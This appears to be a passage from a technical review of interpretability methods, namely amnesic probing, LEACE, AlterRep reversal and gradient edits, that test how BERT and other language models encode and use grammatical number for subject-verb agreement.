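A null result also applies only to the layer where the information was removed. With masked words, removing phrase starts did the most harm in layers 5 and 7, and removing phrase ends did the most in layer 6. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers but not in its final ones.

Removing information in an early layer can fail because later layers may recover it. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from visible words in one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. INLP removes only what a linear probe can read, and only from the hidden states it is applied to, so later layers may still get the information from nonlinear encodings or from other hidden states.

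### Removing number from BERT

Lasri and colleagues applied amnesic probing to grammatical number. They masked the verbs in Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg's Wikipedia sentences and measured BERT's agreement accuracy. Agreement accuracy is a much more specific measure than general word prediction, because it changes only if the model's choice between singular and plural changes.

They ran INLP separately in each layer on nouns, visible verbs, masked verbs, and a mixed set of nouns and verbs, because BERT might encode number differently for different words. INLP removed 17 to 70 directions for nouns, and 13 to 44 for masked verbs in the layers above the starting vectors.

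The result for each layer and each word type is a projector, a matrix that deletes the directions INLP found. Lasri and colleagues applied the projectors either at the subject or at the masked verb. When they used the projector trained for that position, agreement accuracy fell by these amounts:

| Layer of the removal | Fall after removal at the subject | Fall after removal at the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
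| 0 to 5 | 27 to 32 points | 0 to 4 points |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions lowered the score by at most 1 point, except at layer 0, where the score fell by 6 points at the subject and 3 at the verb. The drops of 20 to 30 points therefore came from removing the particular directions that INLP found, and BERT uses a linear encoding of grammatical number to predict verbs.

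The table also shows that BERT needs number at the subject until about layer 6 and at the verb from layer 10. By layer 9, removing number from the subject has no effect, presumably because the information has already moved to other positions. In the early layers, removing it from the verb position has no effect because BERT can still get it from the rest of the sentence.

Layers 7 and 8 are harder to interpret. A probe can already recover number almost perfectly at the masked verb by layer 7, but deleting it there does no damage in either layer. Deleting it at the subject causes a drop of only 9 points in layer 7 and 4 in layer 8. The most likely explanation is that several positions hold the information at this stage, so BERT can still get it from the others when it is deleted from one. Testing one position at a time would then underestimate how much BERT depends on number in these layers.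 Deleting number from both positions at once would help check this.

Lasri and colleagues looked for such recovery by training probes on the verb position in the layers after each removal. BERT's agreement got worse when those probes also lost accuracy and stayed intact when the later layers recovered the number information. This match makes it less likely that the projections merely disrupted some unrelated part of the computation.

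### Separate encodings for nouns and verbs

Applying a projector at the wrong position is an even better control than deleting random directions. Lasri and colleagues found that projectors trained on visible or masked verbs did not hurt agreement when applied to the subject noun, and projectors trained on nouns did not hurt it when applied to the masked verb. At layer 11, the noun projector deletes 39 directions and the masked-verb projector deletes only 26, but at the masked verb only the masked-verb projector hurts agreement, lowering it by 33 points.

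These wrong-position projectors remove directions that do encode number, which INLP found in the same layer of the same model. Removing them does no damage, which shows that BERT encodes number differently at the two positions. It also suggests that the right projectors do not cause damage simply by disrupting BERT in general.

The probe weights support the same conclusion. In the later layers, the directions for nouns and verbs are mostly perpendicular. In the first six layers, they are roughly opposite, and a probe trained on nouns systematically mislabels verbs. Lasri and colleagues suggest that this may be due to ambiguous words such as "hit", which can be a singular noun or a plural verb.

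If the noun and verb directions were exactly opposite, though, they would lie on the same line. A projection deletes the whole line, so deleting the verb direction would also delete the noun direction. Verb projectors did not hurt agreement at the noun, so the overlap in these early layers was probably only partial.

A linear probe trained on a mixed set of nouns and verbs identified number perfectly for every word type, including masked verbs. A projector trained on the same set reduced accuracy at the subject but had little effect at the masked verb. A direction that predicts number well across many words may therefore be a poor guide to what BERT uses at any one position.

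### How number gets from the subject to the verb

The layer results show roughly when information about number moves, but not its route. BERT moves information between positions through attention, which computes weights that determine how much each position takes in from every other. Lasri and colleagues set some of these weights to zero and did not edit the hidden states directly.

In one version, cutting only the verb position's attention to the subject in a single layer had almost no effect. Cutting it across layers 6 to 10 had nearly the maximum effect, but agreement accuracy still fell by only about 10%. Most of the number information evidently reached the verb by another route.

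In the other version, they cut every position's attention to the subject, so that the subject's number could not pass through any other word. Accuracy then fell by up to 40%, with the largest effect when the cut covered layers 2 to 8. Much of the information about number must therefore pass through other words. The drop also means that the subject noun is BERT's main source of number, even though natural sentences often contain other cues, such as "this" or "these" before the noun.

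These cuts are less specific than a projection, because they block all information about the subject, including its meaning. The 40% fall is larger than any caused by removing number, so part of it may have another cause. For instance, without the subject, BERT might make the verb agree with another noun that has the wrong number. The comparison between direct and indirect routes is more reliable than the exact size of either effect.

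Lasri and colleagues conclude from both kinds of experiment that number moves from the subject to the verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other tokens. They add that their method cannot identify the exact layers. Intervening only at the subject can therefore come too late, because other tokens may already carry the number, even if the prediction of the verb does not yet depend on the verb's own hidden state.

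### Replacing INLP with a smaller removal

INLP's many projections remain the weak point of amnesic probing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists as one of the method's assumptions that erasure can remove the target information "surgically". Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested how well this assumption holds for INLP, mean projection and LEACE, using both of the original controls. They tested dependency labels and fine and coarse part of speech, but not number. They left out named entities and phrase boundaries because they could not get the original data.

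With more than two labels, mean projection needs one direction for each, which they computed as the label's mean minus the mean of all other states. These are the word-prediction results for visible words, where BERT's normal accuracy was 94.1%:

| Property | Method | Directions | After removal | After random removal | After returning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 87.1% |
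| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% | 96.6% |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% | 92.2% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% | 96.8% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

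INLP passed the random control only for coarse part of speech. For the other two properties, random removal did more damage than targeted removal, so the experiment gave no evidence that BERT uses them. For fine part of speech, this contradicts the 2021 result, in which accuracy was 12.3% after targeted removal and 56.5% after random removal. INLP needed more rounds in the new run, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute to random factors such as the starting weights.

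Mean projection and LEACE passed the random control for all three properties, and restoring the labels brought accuracy close to the same level each time. So BERT does seem to use fine part of speech, but removing it lowers accuracy by about 23 to 29 points, compared with 82 in the original study. Most of that larger drop probably came from damage to other information.

Part of INLP's failure may come from the way the random control counts directions, which can make the control more destructive than the removal it is supposed to match. Each INLP round adds as many directions as there are labels, but these can overlap. In the runs with masked words, the 900 directions for fine part of speech removed only 440 independent dimensions from the data, while 900 random directions would remove all 768.

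The gentler methods may also leave slightly more of the information they are meant to remove. A new probe correctly predicted 16.7% of fine part-of-speech tags after mean projection and 10.8% after INLP, compared with 13.2% for always guessing the most common tag. This could explain a little of the difference in damage, but hardly a 50-point gap in word prediction. Most of the results also come from a single run.

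The choice of method can change which layer seems to matter most. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on visible words, one layer at a time. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while the LEACE method had little effect before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues also used INLP, but they found layer 11 most important because they subtracted the damage done by removing random directions. INLP's peak at layer 6 is therefore probably due to the number of dimensions it removed.

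These problems are much less serious for Lasri and colleagues. Number has only two values, so each round of INLP removes exactly one new direction, and the random control is a fair comparison. They removed at most 70 of 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did almost no damage. Mean projection or LEACE would need to remove only one direction per layer and would probably disturb BERT less, but there is little reason to think collateral damage produced the original result.

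LEACE also makes it practical to remove a property from every layer, which stops later layers from recovering it. The method computes the removal for the first layer, applies it, feeds the altered states into the next layer and repeats. *LEACE* tests this on part of speech in LLaMA and Pythia models and measures the damage in bits per byte, where a higher value means worse text prediction. Removing part of speech raised LLaMA-30B's bits per byte from 0.62 to 1.96, while random removal left it at 0.62.

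An older method, spectral attribute removal, raised the same model's score to 3.16, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting tokens by their overall frequency alone. The older method does not adjust for correlations between features, and it lacks the term LEACE uses to keep the states centred on their mean.

### Why zero is not a neutral value

Projection sets the coordinate along b to 0, but 0 doesn't necessarily mean "no number". If singular states average 5 along b and plural states average 1, the midpoint is 3, and 0 is farther toward the plural side than a typical plural state.

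For example, a probe with weights b and constant −3 gives the average singular state a total of 2, or a singular probability of 0.88, and the average plural state a total of −2, or 0.12. After projection, every state has a total of −3 and a singular probability of 0.05, so the probe classifies every sentence as strongly plural.

The coordinate now has the same value in every state, one that the original probe classifies as plural. A new probe's accuracy would not reveal this, because a constant coordinate cannot distinguish singular from plural. But the language model's later layers are not retrained. If they use the coordinate as the original probe did, the model will choose "are" every time. On balanced data it will still score 50%, getting every plural subject right and every singular subject wrong.

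The remedy is to move the coordinate to its overall mean, m, instead of to 0:

h′ = h − (h·b − m)b

With m = 3, the example becomes

h′ = (3, 1) − (2.6 − 3) × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 1.32)

The new coordinate is 3, and the original probe gives a singular probability of exactly 0.5. Projection to zero would have moved the state more than six times as far, to (1.44, −1.08). Both changes erase the difference between singular and plural along b, but moving to the mean keeps whatever the two groups have in common. For example, part of the shared value of 3 might encode that the word is a noun.

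*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes the same argument for replacing whole components with their average output. This deletes information that varies across the inputs and keeps information that is constant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise calls zero an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component.

The overall mean is halfway between the two group means only if the data contain equal numbers of singular and plural subjects. If 68% of the subjects are singular, the overall mean in this example is 0.68 × 5 + 0.32 × 1 = 3.72, which is closer to the singular mean. Averaging the two group means, (5 + 1)/2, gives 3 whatever the proportions.

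LEACE avoids the problem with zero because its formula moves both group means to the overall mean. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that plain projection along the mean difference is equivalent to LEACE if the hidden states have a mean of zero and equal variance in all directions. Real hidden states may be far from meeting these conditions. Lasri and colleagues apply INLP without such a correction, multiplying the hidden state by the projection matrices without first subtracting a mean.

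The choice between zero and mean replacement matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on the 1% of a model's individual values most involved in grammatical tasks. In five models whose mean values were close to zero, including Llama and Mistral, both methods caused almost the same pattern of damage, with correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Measuring the means first would show whether the choice is likely to affect the result.

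Even the mean may not be neutral for a model that marks plural and treats singular as the default. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* used sparse autoencoders, which break a vector down into a short list of active features, and most of the number features it found were high for plural nouns and low for singular ones. In Pythia-70m, plural nouns influenced the verb mainly by suppressing a feature that otherwise selects singular verbs. Deleting the plural mark from such a model therefore makes the subject singular instead of removing its number.

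To measure a feature's effect, the study set it to the value it has in the matching sentence of the opposite number. For subjects followed by a prepositional phrase, lowering Pythia-70m's strongest plural feature moved the verb preference 63% of the way from plural to singular. Raising the same feature on a singular noun moved the preference only 26% of the way to plural. Gemma-2-2b showed a similar asymmetry (47% and 25%), but Llama-3.1-8b showed the reverse (33% and 67%), so a default value that works for one model may be wrong for another.

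The results from Lasri and colleagues leave this question open for BERT. If 68% of the test subjects were singular and BERT started near 100%, a fall of 32 points would take it to about 68%, the score for always choosing the singular. Choosing at random would give 50%, and always choosing the plural would give 32%. The largest falls were 32 points at the subject and 33 at the verb, so the projection clearly did not make BERT always choose the plural. BERT may have chosen the singular by default, or it may have kept some number information and made mistakes in both directions. Separate scores for singular and plural subjects would show which happened, but the published table gives only one figure for each layer.

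## Switching number to the opposite value

Removing number should make a model worse at choosing verbs, but so would almost any serious damage to the model. Reversing number should have a more specific effect, making the model choose "are" after a singular subject and "is" after a plural one.

On balanced data, damage alone lowers accuracy to about 50%. A model that scores far below that must still be using the subject's number, but in reverse. A model that guessed on 100 sentences would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting 15 or fewer right.

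### AlterRep and relative clauses

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations on Agreement*, introduced a method for such reversals called AlterRep. It starts with the directions w₁ to wₘ from INLP, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. Any hidden state is the sum of its parts along these directions and a remainder, h_N:

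h = h_N + Σⱼ (h·wⱼ)wⱼ

To apply this to number, take probes that classify a state as singular if its coordinate is positive and plural if it is negative. AlterRep makes a state plural by keeping the remainder and making every coordinate negative:

h⁻ = h_N − α Σⱼ |h·wⱼ| wⱼ

Changing the minus sign to a plus makes the state singular. α, which must be positive, sets the strength of the intervention. With the minus sign and α = 1, a coordinate of 2.6 becomes −2.6, while a coordinate of −2.6 stays the same.

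Every INLP probe will classify h⁻ as plural, unless the original coordinate along that probe's direction was exactly 0. The sign of wⱼ·h⁻ determines probe j's classification. The remainder and the other directions are perpendicular to wⱼ, so they contribute nothing to this product. It therefore equals −α|h·wⱼ|, which is negative when the original coordinate is nonzero. This proof covers only the probes, so an experiment is needed to test whether the language model responds in the same way.

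Ravfogel and colleagues edited information about clause boundaries, not number. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it must agree with "skater". If BERT encoded the verb as inside the clause, it should choose "are" to agree with "officers". The INLP training sentences were all in the past tense to keep the directions from picking up verb number. The intervention changed eight directions at the masked verb, with α = 4.

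Encoding the verb as inside the clause made BERT more likely to choose the wrong form, but only in the middle layers, 5 to 8. The probability of the wrong form, normally about 8%, rose by at most 14 percentage points. In sentences without attractors, where both nouns require the same verb form, it did not change significantly. Reversing random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. A probe could identify clause boundaries with over 90% accuracy in every layer after the starting vectors, so here too a probe could read information in layers where changing it had no visible effect.

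### Reversing number in BERT

Hao and Linzen applied the same idea to number itself. Using k INLP directions from main subjects, b₁ to bₖ, they changed each hidden state h as follows:

h̃ = h − α Σⱼ λⱼbⱼ

Here λⱼ is the coordinate of h along bⱼ, so the intervention turns λⱼ into (1 − α)λⱼ. The effect of α is easiest to see in the earlier example, where h = (3, 1), b = (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 2.6:

| α | New state | New coordinate | Length of the state |
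|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 1 (removal) | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 | 1.8 |
| 2 (mirror image) | (−0.12, −3.16) | −2.6 | 3.2 |
| 3 | (−1.68, −5.24) | −5.2 | 5.5 |
| 5 | (−4.8, −9.4) | −10.4 | 10.6 |

Setting α = 2 moves the state to the same distance on the other side, and setting α = 5 moves it to four times that distance.

AlterRep reverses a coordinate by multiplying it by −α, while Hao and Linzen multiply it by 1 − α. AlterRep's α = 4 is therefore equivalent to their α = 5, since both turn 2.6 into −10.4. Even with these values, the methods can give different results when there are several directions. Suppose a singular state has coordinates of 3 and −1, so the second probe wrongly classifies it as plural. To make the state plural, AlterRep changes the coordinates to −12 and −4, while Hao and Linzen's formula reverses both, giving −12 and 4.

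Their formula can also fail when singular and plural states lie on the same side of zero. If singular states average 5 and plural states average 1, α = 2 turns these into −5 and −1. Both are on the plural side of the midpoint, 3, so BERT might choose "are" every time and score 50%, as if the intervention had removed number. Reflecting states around the midpoint m would avoid this:

h′ = h − 2(h·b − m)b

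This turns 5 into 1 and 1 into 5.

Hao and Linzen edited one layer at a time, either at the subject only or at every position. They tried all nine combinations of α = 2, 3 or 5 and k = 2, 4 or 8. Increasing either value made the effects larger but didn't change the overall pattern. Their main results use the strongest combination, α = 5 and k = 8.

BERT chose the correct form in 91.7% of sentences before the intervention. When Hao and Linzen edited every position at layer 8, its accuracy fell to 15.4%. If every choice had flipped, accuracy would have been 8.3% rather than 0%, because BERT would have chosen the correct form in the sentences it originally got wrong.

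The reversal must also have worked in both directions. If half of the test subjects were singular, an overall accuracy of 15.4% means that BERT's accuracy was at most 30.8% on singular subjects and at most 30.8% on plural ones. A general preference for "is" or "are" could not have made accuracy this low on both.

### Why a strong reversal needs only part of the encoding

A larger α makes it easier to flip the verb, but it also makes the flip weaker evidence about how much of the encoding the experimenter has found. Suppose the later layers simply add up all the evidence about number. A share f comes from the edited coordinates, and the rest comes from other directions or other words. The intervention multiplies the edited share by 1 − α, so the total changes from 1 to

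(1 − α)f + (1 − f) = 1 − αf

The verb flips when this total is negative, which happens when f is greater than 1/α. The edited coordinates must therefore carry more than half of the evidence when α = 2, but only more than a fifth when α = 5.

If f is 0.3, for example, removal leaves a total of 0.7 and the mirror image leaves 0.4, so the model still chooses the right verb in both cases. With α = 5, the total is −0.5 and the verb flips. An experimenter who tried only α = 5 might conclude that the model depends entirely on these coordinates, although 70% of the evidence lies elsewhere. The threshold of 1/α is only a rough guide, because BERT's later layers do more than add. But the risk of this mistake is a good reason to report results for several strengths, including α = 1, which was not in Hao and Linzen's grid.

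### Redundant cues

When Hao and Linzen edited only the subject at layer 8, accuracy fell to 57.5%. Splitting the sentences into two types suggests that the edit did something other than remove number information, although the overall accuracy looks like the result of a removal.

In sentences without a redundant cue, such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy", editing the subject alone in any layer from 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero, as did editing every position. Editing the subject alone had no effect in sentences with a redundant cue, such as "The author that admires the teachers is happy", where "admires" also marks the subject as singular. The 57.5% is therefore probably an average over sentences where the verb switched number and sentences where nothing changed.

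Hao and Linzen then edited both the subject and the embedded verb, which should have reversed both cues, but this also had no effect. They conclude that redundant cues make BERT spread number to several positions, so editing only two of those positions is not enough.

That explanation is plausible in the middle layers, but it doesn't work for layer 0, where BERT has not yet passed information between words. In the example, only "author" and "admires" contain the subject's number at that layer. If editing both had no effect, the intervention must have left usable number information in at least one of them. The embedded verb is more likely, because the directions came from subject nouns, and Lasri and colleagues found that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. The test is worth repeating with directions trained separately on the embedded verbs.

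### The upper layers

The directions from the subject failed in layers 10 to 12 even when Hao and Linzen edited every position. With directions from the masked verb's position, editing layer 12 reduced accuracy to 7.6%, slightly below the 8.3% expected if every choice flipped. The reversal was therefore practically complete, and editing the masked verb alone was enough to produce it.

This is their strongest effect, but it may not be their best evidence about how BERT encodes the subject's number. Layer 12 is the last layer before BERT computes its word probabilities. By then, the directions at the masked verb may encode that the verb should be plural more than that the subject is plural. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* identifies separate features in Pythia-70m for plural nouns, plural main subjects and upcoming plural verbs. Reversing the upcoming-verb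 feature would change the model's answer without changing its encoding of the subject. The results from layers 0 to 6 are better evidence about the subject, because BERT still has to carry the changed information to the verb.

### Repeat runs and side effects

Hao and Linzen repeated the experiment on the 25 MultiBERTs, versions of BERT-base that began training with different random weights. The results were similar, so they aren't specific to one training run. But all 25 models have the same design, so the repetition is not evidence about other kinds of language model.

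To check for side effects, Hao and Linzen also edited BERT's representations of words other than nouns and verbs and measured its perplexity on those words. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the correct word. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing evenly among ten words. Editing the eight-dimensional number subspace had no effect on perplexity, whereas editing a random subspace of the same size multiplied it by 52.8 on average.

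This comparison makes it unlikely that the intervention disrupts BERT in general, but the test is probably easy to pass. Words like "happy" have no grammatical number, so their coordinates in the number subspace may be small, and multiplying a small coordinate by −4 changes little. Random directions may contain much more of the information that BERT needs to predict these words. The test leaves out the words with the most number information, such as "author", so it cannot show whether reversing their number also changes their meaning.

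### Where each study finds number

The position and the layer of a successful intervention indicate where a model uses number. These are the ranges that three studies found:

| Study | Model and test sentences | Layers that matter at the subject | Layers that matter where the model predicts the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasri and colleagues | BERT, Wikipedia | 0 to 8, mostly 0 to 6 | 9 to 12 |
| Hao and Linzen | BERT, templates without redundant cues | 0 to about 9 | 12 |
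| *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* | Pythia-1b, templates and Wikipedia | 1 to 12 | 14 and 15 |

Both BERT studies found that, broadly, the early layers depend on number information at the subject and the last layers depend on it at the masked verb. This agreement is fairly convincing because the studies used different sentences, and one removed number information while the other reversed it.

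Lasri and colleagues and Hao and Linzen disagree somewhat about the layer at which the subject stops mattering. In Lasri and colleagues' experiment, removing number from the subject at layer 7 lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Hao and Linzen describe number as tied to the subject until layer 9 in sentences without redundant cues. The different sentences may explain part of this disagreement, and the strength of the reversal may also contribute. Suppose the subject supplies 30% of the evidence about number at layer 8, and other words supply the rest. Removing number from the subject would have no visible effect, but reversing it with α = 5 would make the model choose the wrong verb form. A strong reversal can therefore make a position look essential even when the model could easily choose the right verb form without number information from that position.

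Reversing number at every position in layer 8 also shows that a linear encoding still has a strong influence there, even though Lasri and colleagues did little damage when they removed number from one position at a time. This supports the explanation that BERT encodes number at several positions in that layer.

Some of those other positions must encode number similarly to the subject, at least in sentences with redundant cues. The directions came from subject nouns, but in these sentences they worked only when Hao and Linzen also edited other words. This fits Lasri and colleagues' conclusion that number reaches the verb mostly through intermediate words. Neither study identifies these words.

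The route seems more direct in Pythia-1b. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* identified ten neurons that process number at the subject, an attention head in layer 13 that carries it to the last word before the verb, and eight neurons that use it there to adjust the verb's probability. Swapping the activity of all these parts between singular and plural versions of a sentence moved the verb preference 83% of the way to the opposite grammatical number. The shift was 82% for natural Wikipedia sentences, so the result does not depend on templates. A second attention head and neurons at the preposition also carried number information, but less of it.

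The main attention head carries number along a single dimension. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) similarly found that one attention head in Gemma 2B writes the subject's number along a direction that later neurons read. Changing that direction could flip the verb's number in both English and Spanish. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* reversed one direction at the last token before the verb in six models, which inverted their preference between singular and plural verbs.

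The early BERT studies did not use these left-to-right models, but they found a broadly similar pattern. Information about number starts at the subject and reaches the position that predicts the verb fairly late in the computation. The main difference is how much of that information passes through other words.

### Does the encoding determine the verb?

Hao and Linzen claim that linear encodings "fully determine" BERT's choice of verb form. They contrast this with earlier interventions, including AlterRep, which changed accuracy by at most 35 points. They take such small changes to mean that a linear encoding influences the model, but that other encodings, possibly non-linear, ultimately determine its behaviour.

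AlterRep is not a fair comparison because its experiment edited BERT's representation of clause boundaries, not number. Clause boundaries affect agreement only when the main subject and the noun in the clause differ in number, so even a perfect reversal would not change agreement in other sentences. The smaller effect is therefore weak evidence about whether BERT encodes number linearly.

The choice of α = 5 is a more serious problem for the claim. The simple addition example shows that a reversal this strong could succeed even if the directions carry only a little over a fifth of the evidence. Flipping the verb therefore shows that the number subspace can control BERT's choice, but other information may normally contribute to it too. Lasri and colleagues' removal experiments help because they show, without an exaggerated reversal, that BERT depends heavily on a linear encoding at the subject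 in the early layers.

The limitation Hao and Linzen concede about their template sentences also applies to this claim. In natural text, a model could use cues besides the subject's number, such as earlier sentences, and reversing number would then flip fewer verbs. Their test also covers only "is" and "are", two very common forms of one irregular verb.

They also acknowledge that a failed reversal does not prove that BERT makes no use of a linear encoding, since INLP may have missed it. For example, if they had tried only directions from the subject, they could easily have concluded that BERT's last layer, layer 12, does not encode number linearly.

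They also conclude that the mechanism behind BERT's verb choice is linear, but the intervention tests only the encoding in the layer they edit. Later layers contain non-linear steps, and a non-linear process can also give the opposite answer when its input changes to the opposite value. The experiment supports the narrower claim that, in these sentences, BERT holds number in a form that a linear edit can reverse, and that its later layers use the edited information to choose the verb.

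### What unnatural hidden states can prove

A coordinate of −10.4 may be far outside the range that occurs in real sentences. If real plural states lie near −2.6, the model has never processed anything like the edited state. If it still chooses "are", it may do so for the usual reason or for one that never applies to ordinary text.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish harmless from harmful cases in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. The distance is harmless if the later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, because −2.6 and −10.4 then have the same effect. It is harmful if the edited state activates what they call a hidden pathway, a part of the model that is inactive for natural states but changes the output after the intervention.

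They build a small network in which this happens. With its classes renamed "plural" and "singular", the natural plural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural singular states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The network outputs "plural" if any of its three neurons is active. The third neuron is active only when the first two values add up to more than the last two, which never happens in a natural state.

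The difference between the plural and singular means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the singular state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two values now add up to 1 and the last two to 0.5, so the third neuron becomes active and the answer changes to "plural". The other two neurons, which identify natural plural states, remain inactive. The intervention therefore produces the predicted answer through a mechanism that the network never normally uses. This happens even with an ordinary mean difference, so avoiding large values of α does not fully solve the problem.

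Very large values of α are still riskier. When Ravfogel and colleagues raised AlterRep's α from 4 to 8, verb errors also increased in control sentences, where editing clause boundaries should have had no effect. The increase was smaller at α = 6. AlterRep's 6 and 8 correspond to 7 and 9 in Hao and Linzen's formula, so their α = 5 is below the values that increased control errors. This is only weak evidence that 5 is safe, since the safe range may be different for number.

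Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested agreement interventions in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Some of their interventions added between 0.1 and 5 times the difference between the singular and plural means. If the two groups lie at equal distances on either side of zero, Hao and Linzen's α = 5 moves an average state by 2.5 times that difference, within the range Liu and Chen tested.

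For each successful intervention, Liu and Chen reran the model, keeping the later neurons within their ranges in ordinary sentences with the same answer. If the new verb preference depended on abnormally strong or weak activity, the restriction should weaken it. They counted an intervention as suspicious if the preference fell by more than the typical strength of the model's preference in ordinary sentences. For the interventions based on mean differences, 0.0% of successes on agreement were suspicious in each of the four models.

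They also measured what this test could miss by adding artificial hidden pathways to the models. When a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, the test detected 80 to 92% of the agreement interventions that succeeded because of the pathway. The test detected at most 1.5% when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination of neuron values was unusual. The good result for ordinary models therefore rules out only the first kind of pathway.

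Measuring how far an edited state lies from natural ones is not a good substitute. Liu and Chen tried to use the distance to the nearest natural state to identify interventions that succeeded through an artificial pathway. On agreement, the AUC ranged from 0.20 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, these misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. This may be because a small change can activate a hidden pathway, while reversing number through the normal mechanism often takes a larger one.

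How much this matters depends on the claim. An intervention that puts the model in an unnatural state can still show that a direction is sufficient to control the verb, whatever happens inside the model afterwards. Showing that the model normally uses that direction requires a reversal that works at realistic strengths, preferably with a check on the later neurons. Liu and Chen did not test BERT or Hao and Linzen's eight INLP directions, so nobody has ruled out a hidden pathway in Hao and Linzen's experiment. The effect of α = 2 on each type of sentence would test normal processing more directly than the headline result at α = 5.

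## Editing hidden states along a probe's gradient

A gradient edit uses the probe to work out how each hidden state should change, whereas projection and reversal start from a fixed list of directions. Researchers keep the trained probe's weights fixed and adjust the hidden state until the probe gives the answer they want. This reverses the procedure for training a probe, in which they adjust the weights to lower the probe's loss and leave the hidden states unchanged.

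### The update rule

Suppose p is a trained probe, h is a hidden state, and z′ is the label that the experimenter wants, such as "plural" for a singular subject. The probe's loss L(p(h), z′) is high as long as the probe still classifies the state as singular. The gradient ∇ₕL gives the rate at which the loss would rise with each value of h, so moving the other way lowers it:

h ← h − η∇ₕL(p(h), z′)

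The step size η is a small positive number, and the experimenter usually repeats the step many times.

With a linear probe, the gradient lies along the weight vector θ. To make a state singular, each step adds η(1 − p)θ, where p here is the probe's singular probability for the current state. The earlier probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) and constant −3 gives h = (3, 1) a singular probability of 0.40. One step with η = 1 moves the state to (3.36, 1.48) and raises the probability to 0.55, and a second, shorter step raises it to 0.66. The edit uses the probe's constant, so the boundary between singular and plural need not lie at zero. Otherwise, the edit is a shift along one probe direction and has all the weaknesses of that direction.

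A nonlinear probe changes the method more, because its gradient depends on the state being edited. Suppose a probe classifies a two-value state as singular if the product of the values is positive. Both (2, 1) and (−2, −1) are then singular. The gradient of the product is the two values in reverse order, so subtracting it moves (2, 1) to (1, −1) and (−2, −1) to (−1, 1). Both states are now plural, but they moved in opposite directions. Adding the same vector to both states could not have made these changes, and a projection onto any one line would not describe the encoding. If an edit like this changes the verb, the model probably uses information that the probe detects, but the result does not show that the encoding is linear.

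The probe's probability never quite reaches 1, so the loss never reaches 0 and the experimenter has to decide when to stop, for example when the loss falls below a threshold or no longer improves. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, limit how far any single value in the hidden state may move. They found gradient edits more reliable than linear ones in BERT's layers 1 to 9 but less reliable in layers 10 to 12. Ravfogel and colleagues call gradient edits "expressive and powerful, but less controllable" than their own linear method.

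Researchers still use the technique to control models as well as to study them. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), for example, uses the gradient of a classifier with two hidden layers to change a language model's tone or debating style.

### Correcting an LSTM's mistakes

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) were the first to apply this idea to agreement, in *Under the Hood*. They studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units each, where each layer passes a hidden state and a memory cell from word to word. They trained probes to predict the verb's number from these vectors. In the second layer, probes on the memory cell averaged 91% accuracy on sentences where the LSTM gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, and 65% on sentences where it did the reverse. The gap was already there at the subject, before any attractor, so the LSTM seemed to encode number badly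 from the start in the sentences it got wrong.

Giulianelli and colleagues used this to attempt a repair. They stopped the LSTM just after the subject and computed each probe's error relative to the correct number. They then moved the hidden states and memory cells slightly down the gradient of that error, with step size η = 0.5, and let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence. They tested this on 41 natural sentences with at least three words between subject and verb, and on nine nonsense versions of each, made by replacing words with random ones of the same grammatical type.

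| Test sentences | Accuracy before the edit | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| Nonsense | 70.7% | 75.6% |

For "An official estimate issued in 2003", the LSTM gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests" before the edit. After the edit, "suggests" was clearly more probable, while the probabilities of the words in between hardly changed. Probes also predicted number more accurately at later words, up to the verb, so the correction persisted as the LSTM processed the sentence.

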